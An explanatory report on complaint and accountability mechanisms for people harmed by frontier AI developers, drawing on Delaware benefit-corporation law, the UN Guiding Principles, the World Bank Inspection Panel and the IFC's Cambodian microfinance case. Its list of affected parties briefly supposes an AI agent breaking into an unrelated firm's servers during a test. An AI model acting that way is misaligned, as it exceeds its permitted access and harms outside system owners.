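# Complaints by affected people against frontier AI developers

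## What a complaint mechanism is and who may use one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Their models answer questions, make pictures, write software and, as agents, carry out tasks on computers across the internet, so the companies' decisions affect many people who never bought anything from them. Some of those people are harmed. They may want money, but often they want to find out what went wrong inside the company and get it changed, and most of them have no recognised place to ask for this.

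Other fields already have complaint mechanisms. Development banks run complaint offices for people displaced by bank-funded dams or roads. Meta pays for an outside board that hears appeals against the company's decisions on posts. European data protection law lets individuals complain to a regulator, which must handle the complaint. Whether a similar mechanism can work for AI developers depends on how it deals with two difficulties. The people harmed are often scattered or unaware of the harm, and the company holds the evidence.

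### Affected parties, complaints and inspection

An affected party is anyone outside the company whom its conduct harms, or is likely to harm, whether or not they use its products. Six groups cover most cases:

- Users. A subscriber follows a chatbot's wrong advice about mixing two medicines and ends up in hospital.
- Non-users whom a user harms. A man makes sexual pictures of a former colleague with an image generator; she has never opened an account.
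- Owners of systems that AI agents enter. During a test, an agent breaks into the servers of a firm that has nothing to do with the test.
- Neighbours of data centres. A family lives beside the gas turbines that power a computing site and breathes the exhaust.
- Rightsholders, meaning owners of copyright and similar rights. A novelist discovers that a developer trained a model on her books.
- The general public. Everyone bears some of the risk if a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon.

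United Nations documents use "rights holder" more broadly to mean everyone, since everyone has human rights. The family and the novelist can rely on long-established pollution rules and copyright law. The general public has almost nothing to rely on, because its harm is spread so widely that no single person bears a distinct or easily proved share.

Standing is the recognised right to bring a complaint or claim and have it examined. *Access to remedy in cases of business-related human rights abuse* (OHCHR, 2024), a guide from the UN's human rights office, applies the word to both lawsuits and complaint procedures outside the courts. The guide describes a grievance as a perceived injustice involving a sense of entitlement, which may rest on law, contract, a promise, custom or ordinary ideas of fairness. A person can therefore have a proper complaint against an AI developer that broke no law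 but ignored its own published safety policy.

A complaint puts a grievance to a body and asks it to act. A complaint mechanism is a set procedure under which that body must receive the grievance, decide whether to examine it, and answer. An email inbox that staff are not required to read doesn't qualify. Inspection goes further. When an outsider complains, a body that can see internal records and question staff establishes the facts. The model for this is the World Bank's Inspection Panel.

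Whistleblower systems, bug reports and audits resemble complaint mechanisms but usually serve other purposes. A whistleblower is typically an insider who reports a breach of law or company policy, and OHCHR observes that companies mostly design whistleblower systems to catch legal, commercial or reputational risks to themselves. Such a system can also serve as a complaint mechanism if outsiders may use it and it offers a realistic route to repair, but many admit only staff. A bug report describes a technical flaw to a company's engineers. The sender is often a researcher who has suffered no harm, and the company meets the request by fixing the flaw, even if the flaw has already hurt someone. Auditors examine a company's conduct, sometimes deeply, but the company or a regulator sets their scope, and an injured person cannot make them start an audit.

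A lawsuit is the strongest of these because a court can compel documents and order payment, which hardly any complaint body can do. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a judge will hear only a grievance that fits a recognised legal claim.

### Who can challenge a developer by default

Contract law protects customers. Someone who pays for a model or accepts its terms of use can hold the company to what those terms promise, subject to any limits on liability they contain. People outside the agreement ordinarily can't enforce it, even if it forbids the conduct that hurt them.

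People with no prior relationship with a company can sue it under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. It is hard to prove causation when the model contributed to the harm only through a user's deliberate act, or to prove injury when the harm is a slightly higher risk for millions of people. The claimant must also give a plausible account of the company's fault before she sees the documents that would prove it.

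Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. This makes boards answerable to owners, and young technology companies have few owners. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms often hold most of the votes in a start-up and sit on its board. It also recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave. The board was supposed to serve humanity, but the investors and employees who got its decision reversed all had a stake in the company. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee, which would change who inside the company watches for harm but would not give outsiders a way to reach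 the committee.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it will pursue. Anthropic is one under Delaware law, and OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Read alone, this subsection seems to give directors a duty to affected people.

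Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or on account of an interest that the company's conduct affects. Directors must still balance these interests, but section 367 limits who may sue to enforce that requirement. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lower of 2% and shares worth $2 million. For a private company worth $500 billion, going public would therefore lower the minimum from $10 billion of stock to $2 million, though still only investors could sue. Open Casebook, a teaching text on corporate law, points out that ordinary derivative suits have no such minimum. Delaware thus made its only duty to weigh the public's interests harder for small stockholders to enforce than the duties of a conventional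 board.

Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the interests of the people it affects. The public sees the report only if the company chooses to publish it or its charter or bylaws require it to.

Even stockholders can find the duty hard to enforce. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the law firm Cooley analyses in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower Financing, a benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash and borrowed $28.125 million from two funds, on terms that could raise their stake in the company from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the three directors who approved the deal, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better one. The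 judge dismissed the case. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies her duties to stockholders if her decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests at stake.

The students and other affected people thus helped to shield the directors in a case in which they had no voice. A later suit could still succeed, though. Cooley's lawyers stress that the directors won because the plaintiffs never pleaded a failure to balance, and that no record proved the balancing had taken place. A large stockholder who could show that a board never considered the people its product injures would have a stronger case. The court also noted twice that the plaintiffs had not used their right as Delaware stockholders to demand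 the company's books and records before suing, a right that affected outsiders lack.

Suppose a man uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman he used to work with. The developer may close his account for breaking its terms of use, but she has no contract with the developer to enforce. She can sue him if she can find him, but she will recover damages only if he has money. To win a case against the developer, she would have to prove that its carelessness caused her injury, and the evidence is in test results, filter settings and earlier reports that only its staff have seen. If the developer is a Delaware benefit corporation, its directors should have weighed her interests, but she can't ask a court whether they did because she owns no shares. A regulator or an attorney general might take up the matter but doesn't have to. She probably most wants an explanation of why the filter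 let the pictures through and a change that protects the next person, but nobody is obliged to give her either.

One reason for rules like these is that directors who owed enforceable duties to everyone their company affects would face suits from opposite sides of every decision. A board that could justify any choice by citing some group's interests would also be accountable to none of them. A complaint mechanism partly avoids the problem because it can give outsiders a right to have their complaints examined and answered without giving them a claim to damages.

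### The UN's eight criteria

The most widely used standard for complaint mechanisms is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of 31 principles from 2011 that create no legal obligations of their own. According to the commentary in Shift's *Pillar 3*, an online edition of the chapter on remedy, even well-resourced courts cannot handle every alleged abuse, so procedures outside the courts have to fill the gaps. Principle 29 asks companies to set up or join mechanisms for the individuals and communities they may harm. In OHCHR's reading, a company without an effective mechanism cannot claim to meet its responsibility to respect human rights. Principle 31 lists the criteria for an effective mechanism, and the table pairs each one with a practical step that OHCHR (2021) collected for private mechanisms.

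| Criterion | What it requires | A practical step |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Intended users trust it, and it answers for the fair conduct of each case | It controls its own budget and decides which cases to accept |
| Accessible | Intended users know of it and get help with barriers such as language, cost and fear of reprisal | It charges no fee and doesn't make people frame a grievance in legal terms |
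| Predictable | It has a known procedure, with a rough time for each phase and clarity about possible outcomes | It publishes its eligibility rules and the remedies it can provide |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | They can comment on the evidence before a decision |
| Transparent | The parties hear how a case is progressing, and the public can judge the mechanism's performance | It publishes how many complaints it rejected and on what grounds |
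| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights | It consults complainants about the form of remedy |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from cases prevent further harm | It records the patterns and causes of complaints |
| Based on engagement and dialogue (company-level mechanisms only) | Intended users have a say in its design, and the parties look for agreed solutions | An independent third party decides where necessary |

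The last criterion addresses an objection to company-run channels. According to the United Nations commentary, a business "cannot, with legitimacy, both be the subject of complaints and unilaterally determine their outcome". Agreed solutions are therefore preferred, with independent adjudication where a case needs a ruling.

OHCHR calls the eight criteria a minimum and warns operators against picking only the easy ones. For AI developers the criteria leave a gap, because none expressly requires a power to open the company's files or interview its engineers. The closest provision in the guide is that outside bodies running part of a company's mechanism should have sufficient access to management. That may be enough in a dispute over a noisy mine, since the villagers can hear the noise, but it may not be for the woman in the pictures, who cannot examine the developer's safety filter herself.

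B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, applied the principles to the sector in *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021). The paper treats remedy as part of operating responsibly, and much of its case is practical: companies can often repair harm fastest by acting directly, and they can learn from early complaints where their products and policies go wrong. Its main addition for technology companies is a broader scope, which should match the range of human rights the company may affect. For an image generator, that has to include the rights of the people in the pictures. The paper also recommends that companies design the mechanism around the people who will use it and work out how it fits with courts, regulators and shared industry schemes.

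It appeared in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and covers technology companies in general. A later report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), found existing remedy mechanisms "struggling to keep up" with the spread of AI. But that report covers governments and businesses that buy and use AI systems, and leaves the companies that develop them to B-Tech.

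### Six stages, and where each can fail

A mechanism can largely meet each criterion and still let a complaint stall partway through. Following one complaint through notice, intake, eligibility, fact-finding, decision and remedy shows more clearly where it stops.

Before injured people can complain, they have to learn that something happened, whose system was involved and where to complain. A fake picture may carry no trace of the model that made it, and a firm that detects an intruder on its servers may never discover that the intruder was an AI agent. Time limits that run from the event make this worse, so OHCHR wants them to allow for the time it takes an abuse to come to light. *Navigating Grievance Mechanisms* (Romis, Brodeur and Aarons, 2026), a briefing for the charity Oxfam, reports that many company channels exist on paper but the people they are meant for have never heard of them.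 Its evidence is desk research and interviews with about six initiatives, chosen because they seemed promising and mostly from farming and clothing supply chains, so it shows how channels fail but not how often. AI developers may also find it harder to publicise a channel than clothing brands do, because the brands know which factories to put notices in.

Intake is the stage at which a body must accept and acknowledge a complaint. A web form that requires an account login excludes all non-users. Fees, forms in only one language, or a requirement to cite the clause the company broke will deter others, and some people won't complain because they fear retaliation. Romis and colleagues attribute low confidence in remedy to people repeatedly getting no response or a poor one.

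Eligibility rules determine which complaints are examined on their merits. Some filter is reasonable, and OHCHR accepts the exclusion of plainly vexatious complaints while warning that they are rare and may hide a genuine concern. The danger for affected people comes from conditions that sound neutral, such as a rule that each complainant must show a distinct personal injury, which excludes all complaints about diffuse harm. The usual answer is to allow representative complaints, which an organisation brings on behalf of affected people, but these raise the question of who authorised the organisation to speak.

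Fact-finding means establishing what the company knew and did. The body investigating a complaint may lack access to logs, test results and staff, may see only what the company selects, or may lack the technical skill to use what it gets. If its members report to the managers whose decision is in question, they also have reasons not to look very hard. Even when the investigators are honest, a developer may cite trade secrets or security to withhold evidence from complainants, who then cannot comment on it.

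Whoever decides a complaint needs to be independent of the people under examination and to give reasons for the decision. Without reasons, the complainant can't tell whether anyone considered her evidence or whether an appeal is worth making. The decision may also lack force. Even if a body is free to conclude that the company broke its own policy, the board may be free to file the report and do nothing, and it faces few consequences for ignoring the finding if nobody publishes it.

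A remedy is whatever repairs the harm, such as payment, correction, a changed practice or a public finding. Romis and colleagues argue that companies that treat complaints as a compliance task count closed cases and neglect whether the outcome was fair or dealt with the cause. An AI developer can delete an offending picture in minutes without changing the model that produced it. If the developer promises a deeper change, such as a filter, someone needs to check months later that it works, because the complainant has no way of seeing this herself. OHCHR advises that no mechanism should make people waive their right to seek a remedy elsewhere, since a complainant who gives up that right in return for an apology can end up with less than she had before she complained.

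## The World Bank's panel: complaints that reach the board

The World Bank lends money to governments for dams, roads, pipelines and other public works. A family that loses its fields to such a project has no contract with the Bank and usually cannot sue it, because international organisations have wide immunity from national courts. In 1992 a review team appointed by the Bank reported that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment at the Sardar Sarovar dam, on India's Narmada river. A year later the Bank's board of executive directors, who represent the member governments, created the Inspection Panel. The Panel says it was created to give people an independent body to which they could bring their concerns and seek recourse.

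The panel was the first body of its kind at a multilateral development bank. The board appoints the panel's three members, each for a single five-year term, and they answer to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Former Bank staff must wait two years before they can join, and members may not work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so none of them has career prospects there to protect.

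### From a letter to an authorised investigation

Suppose the Bank lends a government money to widen a highway, and the works cut two households off from their only well. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2021), a draft that implements the board's 2020 resolution, allows two or more affected people with a common interest to file a "request for inspection" if they are in the country where the project is. A local representative can file for them with written proof of authority. A foreign organisation can do so only in exceptional cases, if it argues that no suitable local representative exists and the board agrees. A single executive director can also file in cases of serious alleged violations, and the whole board can order an investigation at any time.

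The households can write in their own language, without a special form. They describe the harm they have suffered or expect, how the project causes it, and what they think the Bank did or failed to do, but they don't have to name the policy it broke. The Panel rejects anonymous requests, but if the requesters ask, it will withhold their names from the Bank's managers and the government.

They must also show that they or someone acting for them has already raised the problem with the Bank's management, and that the answer did not satisfy them. According to Accountability Console's *A Guide to the World Bank Accountability Mechanism*, people who fear reprisals are exempt from this requirement. For projects that the board approved on or after 8 September 2020, the Panel accepts requests until 15 months after the loan closes. For older projects, it accepts requests only until the loan closes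 or the Bank has paid out 95% of it.

From then on, most steps have a deadline.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to register the request | Panel | 15 business days from receipt |
| Respond to the request | Management | 21 business days from registration |
| Test eligibility and recommend for or against an investigation | Panel | 21 business days from management's response |
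| Authorise the investigation | Board | Currently 10 business days, longer if a director asks for a discussion |
| Choose between dispute resolution and investigation | Requesters and borrowing government | 30 business days from authorisation |
| Try dispute resolution, if both sides agree | Dispute Resolution Service | One year, plus six months if both sides want it |
| Investigate | Panel | A published plan within six weeks of authorisation, then a target of six months |
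| Answer the findings and propose an action plan | Management | Six weeks from the Panel's report |
| Decide on the action plan | Board | Publication within two weeks of its meeting |

If everyone keeps to these times and nobody chooses dispute resolution, the two households wait about a year before the board is ready to meet. A failed attempt at dispute resolution can add another eighteen months.

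In its response, management must say whether its own conduct contributed to the alleged harm or whether the cause lies wholly with the government or elsewhere. It must also give evidence that it followed the relevant policies or intends to. It can also offer repairs. Some cases end at this stage because the Panel may recommend against an investigation if it thinks, after considering the requesters' view, that the offer deals with the problem.

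The Panel then checks six technical criteria, usually after visiting the area. There must be two or more affected people in the borrowing country. They must assert that a serious breach of Bank policy has harmed them or is likely to, and that management knew of the problem and did not respond adequately. The matter cannot concern procurement (the purchase of goods and services for the project). The loan must still be within the time limit, and the Panel must not have dealt with the same matter before, unless new evidence has appeared. The rules require the requesters only to assert the breach, not to prove it. The proof is in the Bank's files, which they have not seen.

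Meeting all six criteria does not guarantee an investigation. The Panel also judges whether the harm and the possible breach look serious and whether the project could plausibly have caused the harm. At this stage, it is not allowed to conclude that the Bank broke its policies.

The board formally authorises an investigation as the last step, but it has very little discretion over the decision. The Panel's recommendation passes automatically unless a director asks for a discussion, and the directors may then discuss only the technical criteria. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the 2020 resolution requires the board to authorise it without judging the merits.

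### Dispute resolution after authorisation

For its first quarter-century the Panel could only investigate. In 2020 the board added dispute resolution, in which a mediator helps the requesters and the borrowing government seek an agreement, and in 2025 it made the Dispute Resolution Service and the Panel separate entities. Mediation is offered only after the board has authorised an investigation. This order helps the requesters, because if the government refuses to negotiate seriously, they can fall back on an investigation that can no longer be refused.

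If the parties reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case. The households may get a new well, but nobody finds out whether Bank staff ignored a survey that showed the old one. The Bank is not a party to the talks. If the talks fail and the investigation goes ahead, the Panel cannot use what the parties disclosed in mediation. This protects frank discussion, but it also means that the Panel has to find separate evidence in the files for anything a party admitted there.

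### What the Panel may open, and what it measures

Once an investigation starts, management must give the Panel all available project documents and let it talk to staff who worked on the project, including those who have since moved on. The investigators visit the site, interview officials and affected people, and hire outside experts. None of the UN's effectiveness criteria expressly requires that an outsider's complaint give investigators this kind of access to an institution's internal records.

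The Panel cannot stop work on the road while it investigates, but it can warn the board and senior management of harm that may soon become irreversible. It investigates the Bank, not the borrowing government, to determine whether the Bank followed its own operational policies and procedures when it designed, appraised and supervised the project, and whether any failure to do so caused the harm.

There are good reasons to use such a narrow standard. Managers can hardly argue that they never agreed to the Bank's policies. The Panel only has to decide whether staff followed the Bank's own rules, which it can often determine from the files. It does not have to decide what the borrowing country's law requires or what an ideal resettlement policy would contain. A board that has approved a policy also has an interest in knowing whether its managers follow it. The same reasoning would apply to an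 AI developer that publishes a safety policy.

But the Bank also decides how much of its conduct the standard covers, which gives it considerable control over the result of a complaint. The Panel's definition of operational policies excludes guidelines and statements of best practice, so a project can harm people in ways that experts would condemn without breaking any rule the Panel can apply.

The requesters' position also weakens after the investigation. Before the board meets, they receive a table of the findings and, after signing a confidentiality agreement, may read the full report at the Bank's office in their country on two consecutive working days. They may not copy or photograph it. This access is meant to let them take a meaningful part in consultations on management's action plan, but villagers who want a lawyer or engineer to check a passage must rely on their notes and memory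 until the Bank publishes the report.

Management then writes the plan. Accountability Console's guide notes that the Panel cannot recommend corrective measures and has no explicit mandate to recommend remedy for communities. Management also reports on its own progress, which the Panel can check only with the board's permission. The Panel decides what to request by scoring eight yes-or-no questions on matters such as urgency and the risk of retaliation. It recommends a check with a site visit if six or more answers are positive, a desk-based check if three to five are, and no check if two or fewer are. Even a check with a site visit covers only the actions the Bank promised, not the government's share of the plan.

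### How often complaints lead to remedy

Other development banks copied the idea and set up their own independent accountability mechanisms (IAMs). Accountability Counsel, a non-profit that advocates for people harmed by development projects, studied their results in *Accountability in action or inaction?*. Its researchers went through all 2,270 complaints that 16 mechanisms had received up to 2022, looking for commitments that a bank or its client had made in response. They also held 45 interviews, covering 25 complaints, with community members and the organisations that had supported them.

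Of the closed complaints, 15% led to a commitment and 10% to a completed one. Among complaints that passed the eligibility test, 46% led to a commitment and 31% to a completed one. If only eligible complaints lead to commitments, then about 32 or 33 of every 100 closed complaints were eligible (10% ÷ 31% ≈ 32%, and 15% ÷ 46% ≈ 33%).

| Point reached | Complaints left | Lost since the previous point |
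|---|---|---|
| Filed and since closed | 100 | – |
| Passed the eligibility test | about 33 | about 67 |
| Led to a commitment | 15 | about 18 |
| Led to at least one completed commitment | 10 | 5 |

Ninety complaints end without a completed commitment, and about three-quarters of those end before anyone has examined their merits. Most complaints end at the eligibility stage. Accountability Counsel calls implementation a critical bottleneck, and it surely is one for communities that have spent years winning a promise. Once a bank or its client has promised something, it completes at least part of the promise about two-thirds of the time.

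Some of the 67 complaints were never suitable because they concerned fraud, which another office handles, or projects that the Bank does not finance. Others involved real harm but arrived too late or lacked required paperwork. Because the totals combine both groups, they show that eligibility rules affect the outcome far more than anything an investigator does later, but they do not prove that the rules are unfair.

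The 10 completed cases need just as cautious a reading. The study counts a complaint as completed once any commitment has been completed, however small, and it found that most outcomes did not fully repair the harm. For the World Bank's Panel, the evidence of remedial action comes from management's own reports, which in most cases nobody has independently verified. Accountability Counsel also campaigns for stronger mechanisms. Its finding that complaints supported by civil society organisations do better may partly reflect those organisations choosing stronger cases.

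Still, some complaints have led to good outcomes. In 2013 people facing displacement by an airport expansion in Phnom Penh complained to the World Bank Group's other mechanism, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, with help from Equitable Cambodia, a local group. They negotiated a change to the project that let them stay. Nine years later Equitable Cambodia took a much larger problem to the same office.

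### Eighteen borrowers and six lenders

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, invests in companies, including banks. The Inspection Panel has no authority over IFC, so people harmed by an IFC investment complain instead to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles both dispute resolution and compliance review and reports to IFC's board of directors.

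For more than two decades, IFC has invested in Cambodian banks that make microfinance loans, which are small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. According to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), the average loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67% to 188% of the country's yearly output per person. Lenders relied heavily on land as security, so borrowers who fell behind could lose the land they farmed to feed their families.

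In February 2022 Equitable Cambodia and LICADHO, a Cambodian human rights organisation, filed a complaint with CAO about six lenders on behalf of 19 borrowers, one of whom later dropped out of contact. The six lenders held about 75% of the country's microloans, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia*. The borrowers described loan officers who repeatedly came to their homes and pressed them to sell land, borrow more or take children out of school to work. They asked CAO to keep their names secret because they feared reprisals.

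CAO's *Cambodia*, the office's public record of the case, shows that CAO found the complaint eligible in April 2022. Some of the parties showed interest in mediation but could not agree on it, and CAO did not decide to investigate until June 2023. IFC's managers then asked the board to review that decision, arguing that borrowers' problems with their lenders lay outside IFC's environmental and social policies and therefore outside CAO's mandate.

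IFC's request for a board review was the first since a 2021 policy made such reviews possible, according to LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO's Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint*. The policy allowed a review only on narrow technical grounds, and The Diplomat's *Will the World Bank's IFC Uphold or Destroy Its Internal Watchdog's Independence* (2023) pointed out that it barred the board from "making a judgement on the merits of the complaint". Twenty-four organisations urged the board not to interfere with CAO, and IFC withdrew the request after a month. The investigation went ahead, but the dispute over scope was not resolved.

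CAO delivered its findings to the board in October 2025. According to CAO, IFC had ample warning that borrowers could become over-indebted. Its own policy paper on Cambodia had raised this risk in 2015–16, and a report it commissioned in 2020 found a saturated market with too little consumer protection. Yet IFC never treated borrowers as a vulnerable group under its environmental and social policies or required the lenders to do so. Some of its contracts committed lenders to principles of fair treatment, but IFC did not require lenders to report on them and did not check compliance after approving an investment. CAO concluded that these failures breached IFC's Sustainability Policy and were related to the harm: lost land and income, hunger, interrupted schooling, and threats.

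The published findings may be milder than the investigators first intended. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) reviewed an earlier draft and reported that it described the lenders' problems in far more detail than the version the board received.

### The dispute over what the policy covered

In IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026), dated 5 February, its managers called the harms to borrowers serious and attributed them to gaps across the whole Cambodian system rather than to any single loan. But they objected that CAO had applied the wrong rules.

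They argued that the Sustainability Policy covers what people do with the money. If a borrower uses a loan to plant cassava, the business activity IFC supports is the cassava field, and the policy protects the neighbours and workers whom that field affects. IFC handles the contract between the borrower and her lender through separate client-protection principles. Neither the policy nor its accompanying standards mention customers as a group to protect. In IFC's view, CAO had widened the policy by treating customers as covered when the policy did not mention them, and had then retroactively found IFC in breach of the wider version, although CAO's mandate does not extend to judging whether a policy is adequate.

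CAO drew the opposite conclusion from the same silence. It argued that the framework applies to all the environmental and social risks of an IFC project unless the text specifically excludes them, and that nothing in the text excludes borrowers. The framework commits IFC to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, and many microfinance borrowers are both. IFC's list of activities it will not finance even mentions microfinance by name, in a clause that protects the land of Indigenous Peoples.

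That clause mattered because seven of the 18 borrowers were Indigenous, and CAO found that lenders had accepted plots inside communal territory as security. IFC replied that the clause concerns businesses that encroach on Indigenous land and was never meant to stop Indigenous people from pledging or selling their own plots. It argued that banning this could shut them out of credit. It added that five of the seven had sold to buyers within their own communities.

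IFC's reading of the policy's wording is defensible. A footnote defines social impacts as those on the "surrounding community and workers", and a customer does not obviously belong to either group. IFC could also point to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank, which have recently limited consumer protection under their environmental and social policies to product safety, although it conceded that the European Investment Bank has taken the broader approach since 2022. IFC's claim that the separate system worked is weaker. Its report describes yearly site visits and continuing checks on lenders' obligations, but CAO found no monitoring of the client-protection principles after approval. IFC accepts in the same report that the investigation "confirmed the need to strengthen monitoring", and it is introducing formal procedures and extra contract terms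 to do this.

IFC also raised a fairness problem that any confidential procedure faces. Its staff first met the borrowers in November 2025, after the investigation had ended, and the lenders had still not received enough information to look up the loans or question the loan officers. Confidentiality protected people who were afraid of powerful creditors, but it also kept the accused from testing individual borrowers' claims. CAO partly made up for this by comparing the claims with lenders' policies, sector studies and interviews with lenders' staff.

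### The board overrules its own office

On 23 June 2026 the board sided with IFC and approved its report. In a statement that IFC (2026) published the next day, the directors said they had "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance". The statement emphasizes the value of microfinance, noting that 1.3 billion adults have no bank account and that IFC's Cambodian clients have reached 1.7 million farmers. It also credits IFC with two decades of work on Cambodian regulation, but it does not analyze the policy's text.

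IFC will still give the 18 borrowers some help. Under a "Special Management Action Plan", it will hire a local facilitator to help them with steps such as restructured loans, deferred payments or changed interest, and CAO will monitor the plan. IFC will also support a financial ombudsman for Cambodia and better certification for about 65,000 credit officers. But the help for the borrowers is an exception that depends on the board's goodwill, not on a finding that IFC owed it. In its February report, IFC proposed taking the 18 cases through the lenders' own complaint channels, which borrowers had told CAO they often saw as another form of pressure. CAO had recommended binding terms in IFC's contracts, including a duty on lenders to report, to protect borrowers who had never complained.

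On 6 July CAO (2026) announced a second, broader set of board decisions. The board had told it to suspend its ongoing cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones, pending a discussion of the policy. CAO listed nine related cases from Cambodia and one from Rwanda. It was also to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help as the first 18 without an investigation. The board has left the question of whether the Sustainability Framework should cover any of this to the framework's next update. In the meantime, CAO cannot examine the same grievance from another borrower.

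CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned the day after the board's statement, effective 1 August. Ferretti (2026), in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, wrote that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision, and after careful reflection". She did not criticise the directors.

Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called the board's decision a "coup" against CAO and the wider accountability system, and objected that it freed IFC's management from any obligation to produce a proper action plan. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) told IFC to "stop deflecting its own responsibilities" and provide a remedy. More than 100 organisations and experts protested, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability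 System* (2026). Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*, a joint statement by campaigners, demanded that the board explain how it reached its decision and publish how each director voted. In August, CENTRAL's *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026) carried a call from Indigenous communities and their supporters in Cambodia to reverse the decision.

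These critics' demand for reasons is hard to dismiss, even though many of them campaign on behalf of complainants and could be expected to object. CAO spent more than two years on its investigation and explained its reading of the policy provision by provision. The board's public statement rejected CAO's conclusion in one sentence, and readers who want the argument against it have to look in the report by the managers under investigation.

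### Three mechanisms become one

Two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the Group's boards had agreed to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism, which World Bank (2026) announced on 9 June. A director general with the rank of vice president will lead the mechanism. It will offer compliance review, dispute resolution and advice, and report directly to the boards.

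The merger's attraction for complainants is that they would have one place to complain. A villager beside a power plant may not know whether the money came from the World Bank or from IFC, yet this now determines where she has to complain. The Bank also says the merger would reduce fragmentation across the Group, and points to more than a year of deliberation, with several public consultations since September 2025.

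The campaigners behind the joint statement still called the merger hasty. Stephanie Amoako, Accountability Counsel's policy director, said the Cambodia decision had sharpened existing fears of weaker oversight of IFC, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report* (2026). She and Megan Pearson were blunter about the merger's wider context in a TriplePundit opinion piece, *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). It describes agreements under which people harmed by a project with two lenders may use only one lender's mechanism. It also says that people living near a hydroelectric project in Bhutan, financed by both the public and private arms of the Group, lost access to CAO.

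The merger has been decided, but the new body has no rules yet, and the announcement gave no starting date. The boards were to begin recruiting its head at once and to oversee a new policy framework, guided by a principle of "non-regression", meaning that complainants should not have weaker rights than they have now. Until the new body starts, the existing offices continue under their current mandates, and the Bank promised that the merger would affect no active or pending case. Within a month the IFC board had suspended the microfinance cases on other grounds. The suspension makes non-regression harder to define, since the new rules could preserve either the rights complainants had before June 2026 or the narrower ones they had in July.

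### Who has the last word on the policy

Reporting directly to the board protected CAO from IFC's managers, who disputed its mandate in 2022 and tried to stop the investigation in 2023 but still had to open their records to it. CAO had no such protection from the directors, who are responsible for IFC's investments as well as its conduct.

The rules protect an investigation mainly at its start. Both the Inspection Panel's procedures and CAO's policy forbid the board to judge the merits when deciding whether an investigation should go ahead. At the end, under the Panel's procedures, the board decides on management's action plan but does not vote separately on whether the findings are correct. In the Cambodian case, the board used its decision on a plan to declare that there had been no breach. It could not decide that question in 2023, but it did so in 2026, after the investigation had finished.

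The directors are responsible for the policy and might reasonably claim to know what it was meant to cover, but changing a rule is different from announcing that nobody broke it. A parliament that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can amend the statute for the future, and the earlier judgment normally stands. IFC's board could have done something similar, because an update of the Sustainability Framework was already planned. It could have let CAO's finding stand for these 18 borrowers and excluded lending practices from the next version, openly and after consultation.

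The board's decisions required CAO and IFC to publish their reports together, so anyone can now read what investigators found in IFC's files and compare it with IFC's answer. IFC is also changing how it supervises lenders, partly because of an investigation whose main conclusion it rejects. Neither result required the board to agree with CAO, but both depended on investigators having access to IFC's records and on the findings being published. A complaint body whose report goes only to the directors would have had that access, but its findings would not have become public.

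## Meta's Oversight Board: a company lets outsiders appeal

The Oversight Board is a group of 21 outside experts who rule on whether Meta was right to remove or leave up a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. The board publishes its own rulings and Meta has to obey them, a protection that CAO turned out to lack in June 2026. But its members cannot search Meta's files, and they are allowed to rule on little beyond individual posts.

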